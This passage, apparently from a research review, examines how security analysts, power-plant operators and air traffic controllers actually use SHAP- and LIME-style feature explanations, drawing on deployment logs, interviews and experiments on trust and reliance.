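Analysts seem to make little use of feature rankings when they triage alerts. In one live deployment, a team of 11 opened the explanations for only 4 of the 17 alerts it chose to investigate further. Analysts are more favourable in interviews, but they mostly ask for context and next steps, which a ranking doesn't contain. Rankings are more obviously useful to the people who build and retrain the models.

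### What commercial products show

Some security vendors use SHAP to develop their products, but their customers don't necessarily see its output. CrowdStrike (2019), an American security company, describes applying SHAP to a malware classifier made of decision trees with thousands of features, to improve its own detection technology. In *Cracking the Code of AI Decision Making*, CrowdStrike compares explanation methods for neural networks and rules one out for most networks because it is slow and its results vary between runs.

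Hunters, which sells a detection platform, writes in *Tackling Detection Models Explainability with SHAP* that such products must provide a clear explanation when a model raises an alert. The company uses SHAP values to explain its anomaly detectors, aiming to improve detection and speed up response.

An engineering blog is weaker evidence than product documentation, and a vendor can use SHAP in development without showing customers any attributions. It is unclear how many commercial products display feature contributions and which methods they use.

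Feature-attribution displays seem to have been uncommon a few years ago. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022. Only three had come across a tool that highlighted the most important features, while seven had seen one that showed its confidence in a prediction. Vendors may be moving towards explanations in prose. In *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, CrowdStrike describes research on a language model that writes out its reasoning for an analyst to review.

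### A deployment in a working security team

The most direct evidence of use comes from software logs. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, added explanations to a malware classifier that a large company's security team already used. The security team had 11 analysts, and a different one took the lead on incidents each week.

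The classifier labeled PDF files and macros, which are small programs embedded in documents, as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool ran TreeSHAP and drew the ten most influential features as bars. Red bars to the right marked features that made the file look malicious, and green bars to the left marked features that made it look benign.

Software recorded clicks and cursor movements in the background, so the analysts could work as usual. Over the whole period, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to "events", which called for deeper investigation. An older explanation tool existed before the change, so the study compares two ways of presenting explanations rather than having explanations with having none.

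| | Before the new tool | After the new tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of period | 36 days | 43 days |
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events where analysts opened the explanation | 2 (22%) | 2 (25%) |
| Average time those events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The jump from 85 to 724 minutes means very little, because the later figure comes from only two events, one open for almost a day and the other for 52 minutes. The time an event stays open can also include hours when no analyst is working on it, such as overnight.

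Analysts sometimes promoted an alert without concluding that the file was malware. The classifier had classified 11 of the 17 files as benign, and the analysts eventually reached the same verdict on 10 of those. Their verdicts matched the classifier's in almost every event, whether or not they had opened the explanation. The one recorded disagreement was in a case still under investigation, where nobody had opened the explanation.

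### Why the analysts left the explanations closed

Part of the reason was the tool's location. The classifier's verdict appeared in the incident-tracking system, where the analysts did most of their work, but the explanation was in a folding menu in a separate file-scanning program. Nyre-Yu and colleagues held a one-day training session to make up for this, but some analysts couldn't attend and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool. The problem seems to be common. A 2026 survey of alert screening by Ndichu and colleagues lists weak integration with existing tools among the most persistent barriers to explanations in SOCs. It also lists explanations that don't correspond to concepts analysts work with, and delays during live investigations.

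A better location might not have been enough, however, because Nyre-Yu and colleagues found that checking the model was not part of the analysts' job. The analysts had to decide whether a file was a threat, and working out why any one detector had classified it as it did took them away from that task. The classifier was only one of several detectors. Other software had already dealt with the obvious malware, so the analysts saw the hard cases, on which good detectors often disagreed.

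The analysts also had evidence that was easier to use. They could open the suspicious file or consult displays their colleagues had designed using analysts' feedback. Nyre-Yu and colleagues suggest that following the same manual steps for every file, whichever detector flagged it, may also keep judgements consistent.

The explanation gave analysts more to read without saving them any of these steps. It might list a feature called "pdf text keyword view" with a long red bar, but it didn't link to the words in the PDF that had produced the bar. An analyst who wanted to check the feature had to look for them in another program.

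Another reason Nyre-Yu and colleagues give is that the analysts already trusted the classifier. The logs can't confirm this, because an analyst who trusted the verdict completely would leave the same record as one who ignored it or one who never found the menu. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a 16-question survey, but only one of the 11 analysts completed it.

### What 17 events can't show

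Two openings in eight events are too few to estimate a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%, and one more opening would have raised the observed rate from 25% to 38%. The new tool could have doubled or halved the analysts' interest without the study detecting it.

A larger gap is that Nyre-Yu and colleagues report openings of the explanations only for the promoted events, not for the other 2,817 alerts. Yet the tool was supposed to speed up triage, and most triage ends with an analyst closing the alert. If analysts sometimes glanced at the bars to dismiss a harmless file, the results don't include those cases.

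The four events with opened explanations do seem to have been unusual. They all stayed open for at least 48 minutes, with a median of 86 minutes, compared with a median of 11 minutes for the 12 other events with a recorded closing time. A puzzling file takes longer and also gives an analyst more reason to look at everything available, so the difference doesn't show that the explanations slowed people down.

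The study also can't show whether the explanations improved accuracy. Nyre-Yu and colleagues state that they did not, but the logs recorded analysts' agreement with the classifier, which doesn't show whether its verdicts were correct. Measuring accuracy requires controlled tests with known answers. The researchers also call it a "false premise" that understanding the model's reasoning would help with triage. Their account of the workflow makes their view plausible, but analysts opened the explanations four times, which is too few to prove it.

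### Why model maintainers were more interested

At this company, most of the people who triaged alerts did not maintain the classifier. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of the maintainers for an hour each. One had helped create the models, another also worked as an analyst, and the third retrained the classifier every week or month.

Maintainers look for files that the classifier got wrong or that were hard for it to classify. They establish whether each file really was malicious, sometimes by repeating the analyst's investigation, and decide whether to add it to the training data. Attributions are useful here because maintainers are examining how the model reaches its predictions. The interviewees could imagine using the tool to study the model's errors, think of new features and find similar files.

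All three wanted more than ten bars, though, including a figure for the model's confidence. They also wanted the total of all the contributions, because the classifier had hundreds of features. In a hypothetical case, the ten largest contributions might add up to +0.30 and several hundred small ones to −0.35. The screen would then show mostly red bars beside a verdict of "benign". Other requests included definitions of the features, their importance across the whole model, and the part of the file that triggered each one.

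This is only evidence of interest, because Nyre-Yu and colleagues didn't log whether the maintainers went on to open the tool. Three people at one company also can't represent the profession. The maintainers could retrain only the models that the company had built. Its other detectors came inside purchased products, and the vendor's engineers are best placed to act on attributions for those. That fits CrowdStrike's description of how it uses SHAP.

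The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts mostly agreed with the model. If analysts rely on a mistaken verdict and a maintainer then uses their decision as the correct label, the model could be trained on the mistake in the next round. A maintainer who looked at the attributions might notice that the verdict relied on something irrelevant, such as the connection start times in CTU-13.

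### One scan alert in four versions

In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. They showed participants alerts about a simple network scan and displayed the explanations directly, so no one had to find them in a menu.

One alert came from a hand-written Suricata rule that flags a source sending more than 50 connection requests in a second. Participants could read the rule. The other alert came from a neural network trained on a public dataset, and participants saw it with no explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation was a table of the three highest-scoring features, with a short description of each feature. Another table summarised the training data.

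In the SHAP version, the top three features were an unusual protocol value (0.18), a packet-lifetime setting of 254 (0.14) and a window size of zero (0.09). One participant liked seeing features "I never would have thought of checking" and expected to work faster by starting with the most important ones. But an analyst couldn't tell from the table whether a surprising feature was a real clue or a quirk of the dataset.

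The participants generally saw no time advantage in either kind of alert. They found the rule-based alerts detailed and easy to understand, though most participants were used to such alerts. They thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge and skill, partly because there were more features to consider. They were also unsure how to correct the model's future predictions.

Many interviewees wanted to know more about the model than LIME and SHAP could show them. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had expected to hide such details and adapt the explanations to what analysts already knew. It also seems to conflict with the Sandia results, where analysts showed little curiosity about the model, but the circumstances were very different. The Sandia analysts had a queue to clear and a classifier they knew, while the interviewees were being asked by a researcher about an unfamiliar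 model.

Interviewees wanted some information about models that had little to do with their inner workings. When discussing what makes a good alert, they asked how accurate the rule or model behind it had been in the past. If 95 of the last 100 alerts of one kind had been harmless, knowing this would help an analyst decide how much effort to spend on the next one. Feature rankings do not include this information. Interviewees also asked what earlier investigations of the same alert type had found, where the sensor was in the network, and which systems the SOC was supposed to protect.

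### Scores that analysts misread

An attribution divides up a score, so it can help only if the reader knows what the score means. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) found that analysts often didn't know. They watched six US Navy analysts think aloud while using two detection tools on an isolated test network of about 1,000 addresses. During each 75-minute session, a team of mock attackers planted malware, stole an administrator's credentials, moved to another machine and copied out data. The study didn't test LIME or SHAP.

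One tool, a commercial malware detector, scored files from 1 to 10 and always displayed a confidence level of 100%. An analyst noticed this and asked, "Why trust this score?" The suspicion was reasonable, because analysts can't use a constant confidence level to tell good predictions from bad ones.

The other tool, a government-owned anomaly detector called Situ, gave higher scores to more unusual network traffic. The researchers had explained the scores before the session, but only one of the six analysts later claimed to understand how the software calculated them. Some didn't grasp the difference between unusual and malicious traffic. Some also invented their own ways of reading the scores. One looked only at traffic that scored above a personal threshold, then dismissed any that carried little data.

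On average, an analyst using Situ mistook harmless activity for an attack in 57% of their conclusions, compared with 28% when using the malware detector. This isn't a fair comparison of the tools because they did different jobs. The malware detector pointed to suspicious files, while Situ left the analysts to work out which unusual traffic mattered.

One analyst checked which of Situ's underlying models had contributed most to a score, which is close to reading an attribution. That analyst's conclusions were false 71% of the time. A single analyst is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described.

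### What practitioners expect from explanations

Mink and colleagues interviewed a broader group, so their results are harder to apply to triage. Only two of the 18 participants were security analysts. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

The researchers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

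| Explanation | Had already encountered it | Thought it would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted features | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Prediction confidence | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Similar examples | 3 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| The object's relevant history | 4 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

Most of the favourable answers about highlighted features must have come from people with no experience of them in a tool. The example was also unusually clear: a file was malicious because it sent requests to servers that attackers were known to control. A real ranking is more likely to contain an item such as "pdf text keyword view", which the participants might have liked less.

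Their two main purposes were to check whether the model was correct (ten participants) and to understand the security event itself (nine). A manager hoped to learn which characteristics to watch for in future attacks. A researcher wanted to show customers evidence to make the results more convincing.

In slides about the study, Mink and colleagues quote an engineer who would accept an alert if the explanation matched expectations and otherwise assume it was a false positive. An engineer following that rule would dismiss a new kind of attack, because nobody yet expects its features. Yet one advantage the participants saw in machine learning was that it could learn patterns people haven't thought of.

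Some participants also doubted that explanations would save work. One of the two analysts saw a disconnect between an algorithm's output and what an analyst would do with it. A manager knew of no one who acted on an alert without investigating first, so an explanation would be an extra step. An engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade someone to dismiss a real attack. Mink and colleagues also found that rules aren't always easier to understand than models. One manager described tracking down a rule's author to ask what it meant.

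Explanations address only part of what keeps practitioners from adopting these tools. Ten participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool, the same number that named usability. They also saw false alarms as a major weakness of machine learning.

### Would analysts accept less accurate output?

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts on four continents for *Too Much to Trust?*, the largest of these studies. They report that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

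This claim has little support. It appears to rest mainly on one interviewee, who thought that extra information supplied with an alert could still save time about 60% of the time if it were 60% accurate, and that analysts would learn from experience when to disregard it. The interviewee was not talking about a less accurate detector, and Rastogi and colleagues give no survey percentages on the question.

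The interviewee also overlooks the harm wrong hints can do. Suppose a correct hint saves an analyst 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10. If 60% of hints are correct, the analyst loses an average of one minute per alert (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1). A wrong hint that leads someone to close the alert for a real attack would do far more harm.

In the interviews, analysts said that during triage they looked for a short summary, a recommended action, and known signs of an attack, such as a malicious domain. They also wanted to know how an alert related to other alerts, since an attack usually sets off more than one. They rarely mentioned feature-contribution charts, and one second-tier analyst said detailed feature scores wouldn't be the first thing to look at.

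Rastogi and colleagues found that analysts' needs varied with their roles. First-line analysts preferred brief outputs, and second-tier analysts wanted an account that connected events across systems. Third-tier analysts were more interested in the model's internals and its uncertainty, although the researchers interviewed only four of them. The researchers propose a display that shows first-line analysts a label, a threat score and a summary, and includes feature attributions only in the expert view for the third tier. This nearly reverses the usual argument for feature rankings, which is that they give first-line analysts a quick reason to believe or doubt an alert.

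Some interviewees valued attributions for slower work. One thought they made it easier to explain a risk to others, and another would use them in deeper investigations but not in quick triage. A third described using SHAP values to choose which inputs to change when testing a model's robustness, which is closer to maintenance than to alert handling.

Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve in which trust rises with the amount of explanation, peaks, and then falls as the detail becomes overwhelming. They derived it by coding interview statements for complexity and trust. In the 20 entries they publish, average trust keeps rising with complexity, from 4.8 out of 10 for low to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. They left out other entries for lack of space, so the full data may look different. Several interviewees complained of too much detail, but the position of any peak is a guess.

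### Stated preferences and recorded behaviour

The five studies differ in whom they asked and in what they recorded, and only two of them observed analysts at work.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | 11 analysts, then 3 maintainers | Live work, then interviews | Logs of opened explanations, then opinions |
| Oesch and colleagues | 6 Navy analysts | Simulated attacks | Conclusions drawn, comments and a survey |
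| Eriksson and Grov | 10 SOC staff | Interviews about a mock alert | Opinions |
| Mink and colleagues | 18 practitioners, 2 of them analysts | Interviews with described examples | Opinions |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 248 surveyed, 24 interviewed | Survey and interviews | Opinions |

In the Navy study, Oesch and colleagues asked the analysts whether they would use Situ if it were part of their work environment. Every comment the researchers counted was positive, but more than half of the conclusions those analysts had drawn with Situ were false. The comments may still have been sincere, because analysts don't learn during a shift which of their conclusions were wrong.

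An interview also removes the main drawback of an explanation, which is that reading it takes time from the next alert. Someone who finds interesting things in a table when asked to study it for several minutes might never open it with 40 alerts waiting. Recruitment may widen this gap between interviews and daily work, since people who volunteer to talk about explanations are probably more interested in them than their colleagues are. Rastogi and colleagues relied partly on participants to recruit others and acknowledge that this can produce an unrepresentative sample.

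The Sandia logs only show what analysts did with a chart in a collapsible menu in the wrong program. The analysts might have treated a short reason beside the verdict differently. A SOC could test whether lack of interest or poor placement explains the behaviour by showing the reason in the main queue to half of its analysts and logging what all of them do with every alert, including the ones they close.

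## How do plant, grid and air-traffic operators use them?

Most of the evidence about operators comes from interviews and simulations rather than live control rooms. Five power-plant operators gave their highest rating to a chart of sensor contributions because it would show them where to send a colleague. Eleven experienced air traffic controllers preferred a proposed solution with no explanation because they could decide faster. Grid researchers have computed SHAP rankings for several tasks, but there is little sign that operators have tried them.

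### Differences from a SOC

In a plant, an item in a ranking usually refers to a physical component, so an operator who sees a bearing temperature can send someone to the bearing, whereas an analyst who sees "average connection length" can only look at more data. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues) describes this work at Boxberg, a coal-fired plant in Germany. Four or five operators run one of its units from a control room, in shifts of 8 to 12 hours. They follow the alarms, the message log and the trends of many signals, while field operators inspect and repair equipment. One field operator pointed out that someone beside an engine may hear it running strangely, which nobody in the control room can do.

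The pace is different too. The supercomputing centre described earlier received at least 24,000 network alerts a day, whereas Boxberg's operators call a shift good if little or nothing happens. When something goes wrong, their work increases sharply and the relevant signals may be spread over several screens. An explanation would have to be useful in those rare busy periods, to people who may not have looked at one for weeks.

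Operators also have older process alarms, which sound when a reading crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. The alarm identifies the sensor, and a written procedure may tell the operator what to do. A machine-learning detector can react to an unusual combination of readings that are all within their limits, and there may be no procedure for that combination. A feature-attribution ranking could help by pointing the operator to the equipment involved, and so to the procedures that cover it.

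False alarms and missed faults can both have physical consequences. Shutting down the 900-megawatt Boxberg unit for an hour because of a false alarm could remove 900 megawatt-hours from the grid, while keeping it running with a real fault could wreck a machine. Air traffic controllers can't pause the process to read an explanation, because the aircraft keep moving.

### What practitioners said about alarms

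For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who work on protecting these systems. Their 2024 poster lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the practitioners they interviewed, so the results don't describe only the people on shift.

The practitioners' work included raising alarms when something looked abnormal, coordinating the operators' response, and analysing data to improve the alarm rules. AI-based detectors are not commonly used for this. The practitioners often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing the cause of an alarm, and Fung and colleagues propose designing AI tools for those tasks.

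In the same team's tests on attacked plants, the attacked component usually did not rank first, although diagnosis would seem to be the best use for a ranking of components.

Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology were two of the obstacles to adopting AI. Attribution methods don't solve either problem, because they can't rank a pump whose readings nobody records, and plant operators who distrust a vendor's detector have little reason to trust the explanations supplied with it.

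Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that demonstrate how a model works. During a pilot, staff could compare the rankings with past faults with known causes. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues, in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, also began with interviews, in their case with security experts, so that real plants would be more likely to use a machine-learning defence.

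### An anomaly display for a power plant

Dix and colleagues showed explanations to people who run a power plant. The researchers came from the automation company ABB, the consultancy Capgemini and LEAG, which operates the Boxberg plant. They had ten years of archived data from a 900-megawatt unit at Boxberg and used an autoencoder trained on normal operation.

On the display, the operator selects an area of the plant, such as the coal-grinding system, and sees anomaly scores over time. The operator can then select an anomaly to see four explanations.

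| Explanation | How the software produces it | What the operators said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar past anomalies | Groups anomalies that have similar errors across the sensors | Helpful if someone has already found the cause |
| Ring chart of sensor contributions | Adds up each sensor's reconstruction errors during the anomaly | Shows where to send the field operator |
| Actual and expected trend | Plots a sensor's readings against the autoencoder's reconstruction | Saves looking up the sensor's limits by hand |
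| Related alarms | Lists the alarms from the same period | Speeds up the search for relevant alarms |

The ring chart is a feature attribution, although it uses neither LIME nor SHAP. If three sensors have total errors of 6, 3 and 1, the chart gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Errors of 60, 30 and 10 would produce the same chart, so the operator needs the anomaly score to see how serious the situation is. The chart essentially ranks sensors by raw error, a method that did better than SHAP at the moment of the alarm in Fung's tests on attacked plants.

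In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five control-room and field operators during a regular training day at LEAG's simulator centre. The operators had between a few months and about 40 years of experience. After a presentation to the whole training group, each of the five was interviewed for about 15 minutes and rated the parts of the display from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

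All five found the display very helpful and gave the ring chart the highest rating. The operators said the related alarms were useful because they would otherwise have to search for the relevant ones themselves. This surprised the researchers, who had doubted the value of repeating alarms already on the control system's screens.

The display identified equipment by standard industry codes, such as "Q0HFC10" for the coal-grinding system. Experienced control-room operators can read these codes, but a new field operator may not know where to go. After the interviews, the researchers added a decoder for the codes and a short written summary of each anomaly.

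The operators had more doubts about buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly. They worried about "chronic dissenters" who would reject everything. If the model learned from those rejections, it might stop showing real anomalies. They also expected colleagues to write conflicting explanations of the same event. The operators agreed that the software should alert them but never intervene by itself.

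These are favourable opinions from five people whose employer helped to develop the tool. The software ran on exported data, not in the live plant, and the operators didn't diagnose any faults with or without the ring chart. The repair log that field operators keep might allow a better test, because researchers could check whether the chart for a past anomaly pointed to the equipment that was later repaired.

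Showing similar past anomalies could help even when the ring chart is wrong. Suppose a blocked coal mill always produces its largest error on a sensor further along the line. A field operator following the chart would go to the wrong place every time. But the pattern of errors would match the previous blockage, and the real cause would be in the log.

### Why experienced controllers preferred no explanation

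Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. When two or more are on course to come closer than that, which controllers call a conflict, at least one must change course. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested explanations for software that proposes these course changes.

They recruited 11 experts and 10 students near the end of their training. (The paper's abstract gives the group sizes the other way round.) Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The software used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of candidate solutions and keeps mostly the better ones. Participants saw its chosen solution in three forms:

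- The "black box" showed only the proposed routes and the instructions to give each aircraft.
- The heat map added coloured areas to the radar picture, green where an aircraft could safely fly and red where it would cause a conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the consequences of waiting.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic, studied one of the displays for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they would choose. The results show how much explanation controllers want when a decision is urgent, but they aren't evidence about LIME or SHAP in particular, because none of the displays is a feature ranking.

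All 11 experts said afterwards that they preferred the black box. It was easier to understand and let them decide sooner. Six of the ten students favoured it too, while three favoured the heat map and one the storyboard. Trust in the solutions did not differ significantly between the displays. Among the experts, a measure of acceptance based on brain activity was highest for the storyboard, contrary to their stated preference, but that difference was not significant either.

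Controllers objected to the fuller displays because the heat map could hide important information on the radar and the storyboard took too long to read. Some also disliked proposals that differed from their own plans, because these made them think twice. One was reluctant to accept someone else's solution in case it went wrong and he couldn't recover quickly.

The participants dealt with one conflict at a time, but a working controller has to watch a whole sector. A full workload would leave even less time to read the explanations and check the software's proposals, yet participants said they would be more willing to accept those proposals when they were busy.

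Hurter and colleagues found that students trusted the solutions more and rated the displays as more usable than experts did. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* similarly reports that less experienced controllers, compared with experts, thought the AI had a greater effect on their work. Studies that recruit mainly students could therefore overstate how welcome explanations would be in an operational control centre.

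Explanations may be more useful when there is no immediate decision to make. Many of Hurter's participants thought the fuller displays could be useful for training. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary analysis of 11 operational goals, finds a clear need when controllers want to document their decisions and reasons, for instance in a report. It finds less need when the software's advice matches the controller's own plan. A controller writing a report has time to read a ranked list, but the decision has already been made, so the list can only help to explain it.

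### Feature rankings in aviation

Researchers have also applied LIME and SHAP to air traffic. Hurter's study was part of ARTIMATION, an EU-funded project on transparent AI for air traffic management. According to the European Commission, the project chose two tasks, predicting delays and resolving conflicts, and considered LIME and SHAP for adding explanations. Controllers who evaluated explanations of predicted take-off delays preferred a version designed around the user. Delay predictions support planning, so a controller has more time to read an explanation than when resolving a conflict.

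*A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI* (2023) describes a tool that predicts which runway exit an aircraft will take and ranks the three features that contributed most to the prediction. Twelve participants used it in 67 simulated trials with aircraft on final approach, in non-routine situations. The study aimed to measure how the explanations affected trust, but more trust would be an improvement only if the predictions were reliable enough to justify it.

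Another EU project, TAPAS, held a week of trials with controllers on operational platforms. It tested explanations for managing traffic flow, which is not safety-critical, and for resolving conflicts, which is. The European Commission quotes a project member calling user acceptance "impressive", but this is the project's own assessment. The explanations also combined information from the AI with interactive graphics, so the result isn't evidence for feature rankings alone.

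### How a SHAP ranking could enter a grid decision

*A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury, Li and Wang, 2026) lists several earlier uses of SHAP in power systems. One is assessing transient stability, which means whether generators stay in step after a sudden disturbance such as a short circuit. Engineers can simulate this in detail, but a trained model can estimate it quickly from the grid's present state.

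In an invented example, a model estimates a risk of 0.80 that the generators would fall out of step if a particular line failed. Its average estimate over the background records is 0.20, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.60 among four features.

| Feature | Present value | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of generator 3 | 480 megawatts | +0.35 |
| Load on line 7 | 92% of its limit | +0.20 |
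| Demand in the northern district | 610 megawatts | +0.10 |
| Output of generator 5 | 220 megawatts | −0.05 |

The operator first has to separate the features they can change from those they can't. They can lower generator 3's output, but they can't quickly reduce demand in the northern district without asking customers to use less or cutting their supply. The load on line 7 depends on where power enters and leaves the grid, so the operator would change it indirectly, by moving generation elsewhere.

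A SHAP value doesn't predict what would happen if the operator lowered generator 3 to 400 megawatts, though that looks like a sensible first option. Generation has to match demand, so another generator must produce roughly 80 megawatts more, which also changes the flows on several lines. The operator would need to run the model again on the complete new state, and preferably confirm the result with a conventional simulation, before giving any instructions.

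In practice, operators would therefore use the ranking to choose which change to test first. That could save time on a large grid with many generators, but experienced operators may already know which changes to try. Only a comparison of operators working with and without the ranking could show whether it helps them find a safe change sooner.

Marginal SHAP also creates impossible inputs here, such as one in which generator 3's output is much lower but everything else is unchanged, which would leave the grid short of power.

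### Influence and vulnerability in the 2026 power-flow study

Chowdhury and colleagues apply SHAP to a different grid calculation, optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without exceeding the network's limits. The full calculation takes a lot of computation, so they train a small neural network to approximate it by predicting the generator settings from the demand at different points of the grid.

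Because the network has many outputs, each input has a separate Shapley value for every generator setting. The researchers average the absolute values:

φ_i = (1/m) Σ |φ_ij|

where m is the number of outputs and φ_ij is the contribution of input i to output j. This ranks the inputs by overall influence, but it removes the signs. If higher demand in one town raises one generator's output by 30 units and lowers another's by 10, the average is 20, and an operator can't tell from it which generator will do what.

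Their main argument is that the most influential inputs may not be the most vulnerable, although other studies have often treated them that way. False data in a highly influential input may also be easy to detect, because it no longer fits the other measurements. The researchers therefore compute a second set of Shapley values on an autoencoder that has learned how the measurements normally fit together. They use the ratio of the two values to identify highly influential inputs whose falsification would be hard to notice.

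They report that this ratio identifies vulnerable inputs better than influence alone on three standard test grids with 30, 57 and 118 connection points. They used synthetic data and compared the results with rankings computed using several attack detectors. The ratio could help a utility decide which measurements to protect, a planning decision made well before any alarm. They didn't test whether a control-room operator would understand the ranking or act on it correctly.

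Claims about operators sometimes go beyond the experimental evidence. Commenting on the Bristol detector in Communications of the ACM, an outside expert says that explainable AI can be a key tool for supporting grid operators' control-room decisions. The researchers had tested the detector on recorded data from a water-treatment testbed. The Boxberg study is the only power-sector work described here in which researchers asked operators for their views, and it concerned a generating unit rather than the grid.

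### Operation, simulation and opinion

The studies with people differ in how closely they resemble an operator's work.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fung and colleagues | 18 ICS practitioners | Interviews | Accounts of their work and opinions |
| Dix and colleagues | 5 plant operators | Interviews at a training centre | Ratings and comments |
| Hurter and colleagues | 11 experts and 10 students | Simulated conflicts | Ratings, brain activity and interviews |
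| *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI* | 12 participants | Simulated approaches | Measures of trust |
| European Commission, on TAPAS | Air traffic controllers | Week of trials on operational platforms | Observation and feedback |

None of these studies recorded whether operators opened explanations during their normal work, as the Sandia logs did for analysts. The gap remains even though user studies of AI explanations are common. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 evaluations of AI explanations with users, of which 33 covered SHAP and 30 covered LIME. Twenty-nine of the 79 focused on domain experts, including doctors, fraud analysts and air traffic controllers.

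The different settings may also explain why plant operators welcomed explanations and experienced controllers rejected them. The Boxberg operators looked at a new display during a training day, when they were not running a plant. Hurter's controllers had at most a minute to study each proposal before drawing their own solution. Plant operators might want less explanation during a real disturbance, and controllers might want more at a planning desk.

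## Do they improve decisions or only confidence?

In tests so far, feature-attribution explanations have affected people's confidence more clearly than the quality of their decisions. In three experiments on fraud detection and similar risk decisions, no feature-attribution method reliably improved accuracy, although several made people more confident. The experiments were too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Explanations seem most likely to help when people can check them quickly and find out afterwards whether their decisions were right.

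### What a fair test needs

A fair test of an explanation compares people who see it alongside the model's score with people who see only the score. If the comparison group has no model, any gain may come from the score rather than the explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) finds this flaw in an earlier study of five anaesthesiologists. The doctors were better at spotting patients at risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model with SHAP explanations, but the study didn't test them with the score alone.

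A test of whether explanations improve decisions should use real cases with known answers. The participants should do the job professionally, since an explanation that helps a novice may tell an expert nothing new. The proportion of false alerts also matters, because people who expect most alerts to be false will judge them differently from people who expect half to be real.

Researchers also need separate results for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. In an invented example, an analyst reviews 100 alerts, 80 of which the model classified correctly, and explanations make the analyst accept more of the model's verdicts.

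| | Score only | Score and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 68 | 74 |

The analyst's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90% for both correct and wrong verdicts. Accuracy rises from 68% to 74%, but the analyst is no better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Accepting all 100 verdicts would have produced 80 correct decisions. The analyst also accepts two more wrong verdicts than before, and these could be missed attacks.

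### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can fail at this by ignoring good advice or through automation bias, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The clearest way to measure appropriate reliance is to record a person's own judgement before showing them the model's.

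| Person's first judgement | Model's verdict | Final decision | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance: the model corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: the person rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance: the person overrode the model |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias: the person gave up a correct answer |

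Unless a study records each person's judgement before they see the model's output, it is unclear whether someone who makes the same mistake as the model followed it or made the mistake independently.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied these changes of mind in an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI. Some of them also saw which features had influenced the advice. These explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But they also increased trust in the AI's competence and made people feel that it carried more of the responsibility, and both changes were associated with following more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects when the advice was right.

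The study randomized only the explanations, so the links from trust and responsibility to wrong decisions are correlations. Classifying prices also differs greatly from triage. Still, the result suggests that the same explanation can make people both examine a single piece of advice more carefully and trust the system more in general.

### The 2026 audit of Shapley explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the largest of the three risk experiments, an audit comparing the decisions people made with eight versions of Shapley values, each using a different background, to those they made with no explanation. They used five datasets: maternal health, two sets of credit records, income data and real card payments from a fraud-detection system. For each dataset they trained two models, a logistic regression and a set of decision trees.

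In total, 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short sentences generated from those attributions, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the raw data before choosing "risk" or "no risk", rating their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and saying whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers assigned the versions at random, didn't tell participants which one they saw, and kept the screen layout the same.

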